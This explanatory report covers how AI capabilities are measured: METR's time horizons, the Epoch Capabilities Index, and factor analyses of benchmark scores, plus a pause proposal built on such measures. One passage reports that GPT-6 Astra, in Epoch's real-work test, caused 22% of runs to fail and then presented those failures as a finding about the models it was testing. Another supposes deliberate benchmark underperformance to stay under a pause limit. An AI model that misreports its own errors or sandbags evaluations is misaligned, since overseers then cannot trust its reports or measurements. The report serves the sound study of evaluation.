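METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, a single number in place of ADeLe's 18 ratings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, at which a model has an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's running list of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

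### From human times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts every task several times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits this curve to the results:

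P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. It completes nine of the 15-minute tasks, seven of the one-hour tasks, three of the four-hour tasks and one of the 16-hour tasks. Each length is four times the one before, so the lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The results are symmetrical about two hours, the midpoint between one hour and four hours on that scale, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours. The best-fitting β is about 0.76 per doubling of task length, which puts the 80% horizon at about 34 minutes.

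The formula is the two-parameter item response model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulties in advance from how long humans take instead of calibrating them on AI systems, so adding a new system doesn't change them. The formula also has a slope for each agent instead of each item, so it treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard.

METR's standard method gives each agent its own slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirms an earlier METR finding that a single slope for all agents predicts held-out results better. A single slope makes the method a Rasch model, in which an agent's estimated ability depends only on its total score. If all agents attempt the same tasks, their horizons then rank them exactly as their success rates do, provided the tasks carry the same weights in both. The human times determine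 only how far apart the agents are and allow METR to express the result in hours. Hours are still useful because someone who has never seen the tasks can understand "two hours" better than "60%".

The test is not adaptive. Every agent gets the whole set of tasks, and only the scoring comes from item response theory.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had 170 tasks. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes people about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine therefore counts three times as much as a task with no variants.

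The people who timed the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the 66 shortest tasks, which each take 30 seconds or less, compared with 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks.

Estimating task length from successful attempts alone probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the longest are likely to give up. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

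### From two seconds to a working week

In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Models from 2024 alone implied a doubling every 143 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

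METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. It had not retested the oldest models, so *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) combined the old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones. In the combined series, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, the same rate as in the old series by that time.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the 196-day rate. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

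Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This roughly agrees with the earlier figures, since a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow at that rate to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared.

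### Running out of long tasks

METR wrote in the title of its November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that a tester can locate a horizon only if the agent fails some of the tasks, since an agent that completed everything would have no 50% point. The January suite had only 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Whether its horizon came out near 6 hours or near 60 therefore depended on a handful of tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

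The November update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. But timing people on such tasks is very expensive. Having four people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks would take about 8,000 hours, more than three times the total human time recorded in the original study, and many of them would presumably fail.

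Where METR has no reliable human times, it has used expert estimates or the times of people checking the tasks for faults. About an eighth of the original tasks lacked measured times. For the larger suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29%, and Cotra notes that the long tasks are the most likely to have guessed times. The effect on horizon estimates seems to have been modest at first. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours reduced 50% horizons by 10–15%. The guesses matter more for models that do well on nearly all the shorter tasks.

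*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to fill in missing human times. It fits the two-parameter model to language models' results on several benchmarks, relates the estimated difficulties to the known human times, and uses that relation to predict the rest. The predictions therefore depend on how earlier models performed, which human timing was meant to avoid. If those models happen to do well on a task that takes people a week, the method will predict that people can finish it quickly.

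Very long tasks may also be the wrong thing to look for. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months can be partly divided in the same way. A team can split up a month-long project, and often works better if it does, though several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. An agent that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by giving the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, so that tasks don't count as hard merely because they are big.

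The November update also includes work that no program can mark as right or wrong. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results don't give a time horizon in hours, but they show that a model with a horizon of about a week on checkable tasks can still fail at work that depends on judgement.

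### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's own results show that human working time tracks difficulty for a machine only loosely. An agent using GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore reflects the mix of tasks much more than luck on any one of them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial reasoning problems are quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

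Human time predicts difficulty much better over a wide enough range. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates on tasks lasting from seconds to hours. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. In their fullest model, each task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So lengthening a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than the single-slope curve.

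Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which has led to a dispute about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which also allows for this variation, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The dispute is about what 80% success means. Suppose an agent always completes seven of the ten tasks of a certain length and never completes the other three. It will complete a task of typical difficulty for that length, but its success rate on a randomly chosen one is only 70%. A horizon based on typical tasks will therefore be longer than one based on random tasks. According to the post, METR reports roughly the first kind. However, METR fits its curve to the pooled results of all tasks, without a separate difficulty for each, and such a curve should follow the success rate on random tasks. A tenfold error therefore looks unlikely.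 In March, METR itself estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, though it was very unsure.

### Whose hours, and which tasks?

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a horizon on its own is not a measure of general intelligence. METR agrees, and applied the method to other areas in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons in most of the areas studied were growing at similar rates, but the self-driving horizon was growing more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An average would depend heavily on the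 weight given to each kind of work.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At that ratio, a two-hour task for a contractor could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

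This difference may explain much of a gap reported by Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. METR had not measured these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. If the in-house figures refer to people who know their employer's code, dividing by METR's factor of 5 to 18 would shrink the gap to between about two and eight times. Errors in the conversion and in-house tasks that nobody could have completed could explain some of the rest.

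The rest may arise because real work is less tidy than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. METR later found that agents' results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A horizon in hours is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job a model can take over, and METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work.

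Even within software, a different collection of tasks would give different horizons. If METR had collected only the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always completes, GPT-5's horizon would have been far longer, with no change in the model or the human completion times. In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, the success rate at each length is an average over a task distribution, and that distribution must still be chosen even when the difficulties are fixed in advance.

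METR answers that an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

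*How to game the METR plot* makes a different complaint, that the steady trend is nearly automatic because METR mostly adds models it expects to do better than earlier ones, and developers are trying to improve on the same kinds of task. The curve fitting doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in a trend over time. But if developers train their models on similar tasks, the horizon could grow faster on this suite than on other work, and adding longer tasks of the same kind would not reveal that gap.

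## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

METR can't estimate a time horizon for a model that completes nearly all of METR's tasks, and any single benchmark has the same limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, gives each AI model a single number.

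The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, but it is not an adaptive test. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, collects other results from leaderboards and developers' reports, and fits one statistical model to all the results.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

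score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response model, except that it predicts a percentage instead of the chance of one correct answer. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how varied the benchmark's tasks are. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all, so the slope is steep.

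Suppose models P and Q have never taken the same benchmark, but a third model, R, has taken both of theirs:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | not tested |
| R | 90% | 20% |
| Q | not tested | 50% |

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2. By the formula, P is 2 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and R is 11 points above it, so R is 9 points more capable than P. Q is exactly at the harder benchmark's difficulty and R is 7 points below it, so Q is 7 points more capable than R. Q is therefore about 16 points more capable than P, despite P's higher percentage, and the harder benchmark is about 18 points harder than the easier one.

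The comparison between P and Q in this example depends entirely on R. If R's 90% should have been 85%, perhaps because its developer used a generous set-up, Q's lead over P would shrink from 16 points to under 14. The real data contain many such links, and the fit uses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all of them together. It does not use release dates or computing power, so a rising trend in the index comes from the scores.

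### Fixing the zero and the unit

As in any item response model, the predictions depend only on the relative distances between capabilities and difficulties. They stay the same if all these values rise by 100, or if they all double and the slopes halve, so someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to Epoch AI's methodology, the current version first makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

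In the founding paper's units, these two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 index points. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51, which converts to about 147 and agrees with the 147.06 in Epoch AI's later data.

The two anchor values are arbitrary, so a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score. Ratios between scores have no meaning, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this is disputed.

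Epoch AI converts index scores back into expected benchmark scores to make them less abstract. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index score of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems that Epoch commissioned. Epoch uses both results as evidence for the same capability.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks

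Epoch's methodology illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

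The last row follows from the formula. α(C − D) is ln 4, or 1.39, at a score of 80% and −1.39 at a score of 20%. The difference in capability between those scores is therefore 2.77 divided by the slope, which is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models between 140 and 150 more than twice as well, but WeirdML still distinguishes models at 125 and 130, which would both score under 5% on ARC-AGI.

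A benchmark therefore measures capability most precisely for models near its own difficulty, just as an item does. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, using Epoch's curves and assuming that scores scatter equally around them everywhere. A score of 50% then implies a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The curve is about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same scatter in scores corresponds to a range of capability about five times as wide.

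The post acknowledges that real scores scatter less near 0% and 100%. Under the noise rule Epoch now uses, the second margin would be about 1.7 points instead of 4. That is still more than twice the margin at 50%. Epoch gets some of the benefit of adaptive testing by adding harder benchmarks as models improve, but it adds them for the whole field, not for each model.

### What the founding paper found

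Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The fit, measured by R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for), averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. A single number per AI model is evidently enough to predict most of the differences between models on a well-covered benchmark. This finding is limited, however, because the models range from Claude 2 to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure would predict that GPT-5 scores higher.

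Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google on images. Random errors would be scattered among developers, so a single capability doesn't seem to fully explain the models' scores. Epoch's data also contain a second dimension, and other researchers have fitted a version of the model with four abilities.

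The paper also compares its capabilities with METR's time horizons. Using about 60% of the models that had both, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

where C is in the paper's original units. On the remaining models it predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. GPT-5, with its capability of 2.65, should have a horizon of about three hours, and METR's own estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

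Few single benchmarks did as well. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR for the comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, reached 0.75. Six beat the combined measure, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon, even though it is a programming benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly programming.

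People can use this link to estimate a horizon for a model that METR hasn't tested, as Naam did when he compared METR's chart with the companies' in-house figures. But capability and horizon have both risen steadily since 2023, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Comparing models released at about the same time would test the link better.

### A range of plausible values

In the founding paper, a model's error bar shows how far its capability can move from the best estimate before the overall fit gets 5% worse. This measures how sensitive the fit is to that model, but the 5% is a convention and doesn't correspond to any probability. Epoch switched to a Bayesian version in 2026 because its uncertainty estimates are better justified and it allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

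The Bayesian version keeps the same curve but also describes how far real scores stray from it. Its standard deviation for a score is

2σ · √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ, which differs between benchmarks, is the noise at μ = 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the noise falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and to 2 points at 99%. Starting from nearly flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, the software then draws thousands of complete sets of values that are consistent with the scores. Epoch reports the mean of a model's capability over these draws, and an interval that contains the middle 90% of them.

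Each draw contains a capability for every model, which makes models easier to compare. If a fit produces 4,000 draws and one model is ahead of another in 3,200 of them, the probability that it is more capable is 80%, given the statistical model's assumptions. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can be misleading. If both models took the same benchmark, an error in its estimated difficulty would move both of them up or down together, without changing which is ahead.

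Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The interval for o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

Epoch models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. A likely reason is that, under the ECI formula, an expected score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% corresponds to one 44 points above. A perfect score provides no evidence for preferring one figure over the other. The model's results on harder benchmarks reduce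 the effect of this choice, but strong models get perfect scores most often.

### Missing, selected and misleading scores

In the founding paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible, or roughly seven per model. Gaps like these are why the index uses IRT instead of a plain average, but IRT still needs enough overlap to place every benchmark on the scale. Epoch now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a model that scored 99% on every benchmark it took could be almost anywhere above those benchmarks on the scale.

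The missing scores are not missing at random, because developers decide which results to publish and may leave out the poor ones. Suppose a model takes eight benchmarks whose difficulty matches its capability, each with a slope of 0.21 and random noise of 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). That noise is equivalent to about 1.9 points on the index for each score. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, the model's estimated capability will be about 1.4 points too high. That would hardly matter in a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it is as large as many gaps between leading models.

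Epoch reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. But outside results often come from different test set-ups, and the software around a model can change its score by tens of points, as the harness results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Epoch also acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far behind these models are. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because if a developer has optimised for most of the benchmarks in the collection, the high scores will still produce a high capability estimate.

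New benchmarks have the opposite problem, because almost every model scores close to zero on them. These scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so they are weak evidence of where it will rise. Suppose the best model so far gets 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is 19 points above that model's capability if the slope is 0.21, but 49 points above it if the slope is 0.08, and it is hard to tell which is right until a model scores higher. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and these benchmarks also had the widest error bars. Forecasts of when models would solve these benchmarks, if based on those estimates, would probably have been too late.

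Because Epoch fits everything together, new results can also change old scores. Lee's analysis for Epoch of GPT-6 Astra's results put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October it was at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This can happen without anyone retesting Fable 5.1. A new model's score can show that a benchmark was harder than it looked, which raises the score of every model that did well on it. When Artificial Analysis revises its index, the series breaks at a known date, whereas Epoch's series is continuous but its past scores keep changing slightly.

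Epoch chooses a task distribution when it chooses the benchmarks, even though the index has no official weights. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it keeps older ones to cover weaker models. It leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. If Epoch added ten mathematics benchmarks, the scale that best explained all the results would depend more on mathematics, and models good at mathematics would rise. The steepness of a benchmark's curve and the noise in its results then determine how much it counts, as the discriminations do in Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS.

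### Rankings and trends

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also calculates separate scores for some subjects on the same scale. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, which means it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to do. In software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1, so the overall ranking was the wrong one to use for choosing a programming assistant.

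By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the record with 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This was above Epoch's trend for reasoning models up to Astra. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the record would have reached about 167 or 168 by the time Fable 5.2 appeared.

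No single benchmark covers a wide enough range of ability to show a trend this long. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the record on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024.

The agreement is encouraging, but it would be more so if the two measures were independent. Both rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding, and developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks. Both measures could therefore reflect faster progress on these tasks even if models improved more slowly at other work. The two estimates also differ by six months in timing and by more than a factor of two in size.

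### Anthropic's version, beside pretraining loss

Anthropic first published its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. This version uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's internal results. *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the card, reports that the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have been tested on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak and Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

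Anthropic also set one anchor incorrectly at first. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version that Epoch uses, and corrected this in its next system card. The two versions are about 4 points apart on the founding paper's scale, so the mistake shifted the zero point and changed the size of the unit, but did not change any model's rank.

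The same post uses Anthropic's scores to predict time horizons. The fit had an R² above 0.99 on a logarithmic scale and predicted 50% horizons of 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR could not check the first figure because the longest task in its suite at the time took people 30 hours. The post recommends comparing the 80% horizons instead, which it predicts to be 5.5 and 2.6 hours, respectively.

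In December 2026 the index came up in a debate about how to slow the development of AI if safety work falls behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, and pause at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text after its first phase of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but objected that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second phase, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

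The comparison with Anthropic's index makes the point. These are its figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
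| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points ahead on the index, which is more than a year's progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, so a limit on loss would have blocked it first, even though it is 12 points behind o3.

Kaplan's other two objections are that developers can change a loss figure through how they set up training or format the test text, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic proposes to use several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

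A limit based on a capability index would also have weaknesses. A company could bring a model's score below the limit by making it fail some benchmarks on purpose or by leaving out results, the reverse of the usual bias. Someone else's new data could also move the score across the limit. Companies that agreed to pause at 180 would also have to freeze the benchmarks, anchors and fitting method, and the frozen benchmarks would gradually saturate. Loss has the advantage of coming from one measurement on one model, but each company measures it with its own code and text, so only the trends are comparable between companies.

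### Equal scores, unequal work

In October 2026 Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

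Every one of those tasks would still have gone back for revision. The 65% may also be mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put in far too much information, even though it had plenty of examples to follow.

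The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On tasks from Epoch's work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but neither met the employee standard on any task.

So two models with almost the same index score differed by 17 points on real work. Chance may account for some of this, since there were few tasks and people graded them by hand. But if the tasks and grading were much the same in both months, then after the tie in October, Fable gained 17 points between versions and Astra gained none, even though both rose on the index.

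Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmarks can diverge from real work. Benchmark makers usually aim to separate the newest models from older ones, not to compare models with people. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train for them. The models in the October test did best at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear, and worst at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Adding more benchmarks like the existing ones would make the index more precise, but it would still include few tasks that require these skills.

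The scale also shifts in Epoch's test of how well models do Epoch's own work. The team dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. A model's average on the remaining tasks therefore understates the share of Epoch's work it can do.

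## One ability or several: what factor analyses of models show

The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work raises the question of whether one capability explains all of a model's results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, estimates how many abilities a set of scores reflects.

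### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, general intelligence or *g*, produced it.

In a one-factor model, each test score combines the general factor with something peculiar to that test. A test's *loading*, λ, is its correlation with the factor. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between tests i and j is

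r = λᵢ · λⱼ

In a one-factor model, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the products of each pair of loadings. A researcher sees only the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of the first loading. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so this factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests, or 65% on average. With four or more tests, the model requires different sets of correlations to give the same loading, so the data can contradict it.

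If the model fits, one number per test-taker preserves most of the information in the scores, but this does not show that one ability caused them. Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so they will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A general factor will then account for about half the variance, even though nobody in the example has a general ability. Human data look similar, with average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

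Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes it. He lists two other explanations for the pattern that don't require such a capacity. Abilities may help one another to develop, or different tasks may call on some of the same mental processes. In AI models, the pattern could also have other causes, such as shared training data and developers who work on every popular benchmark at once.

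### A stronger general factor than in people

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The small gap between those two figures suggests that the benchmarks may not measure abilities as distinct as their names imply. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that *construct validity*, the requirement that a test measure what its makers intend, has two parts. Tests of the same ability should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Epoch's benchmarks have good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. A good result in mathematics predicts a good result in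 coding almost as well as it predicts another good result in mathematics. However, some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common, and a correlation of 0.73 among five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

Epoch also ran a *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights ran from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is close to a plain average. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the scores of the five most similar models. The filled-in scores follow patterns already in the data, which may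 have made the first component look stronger than it is.

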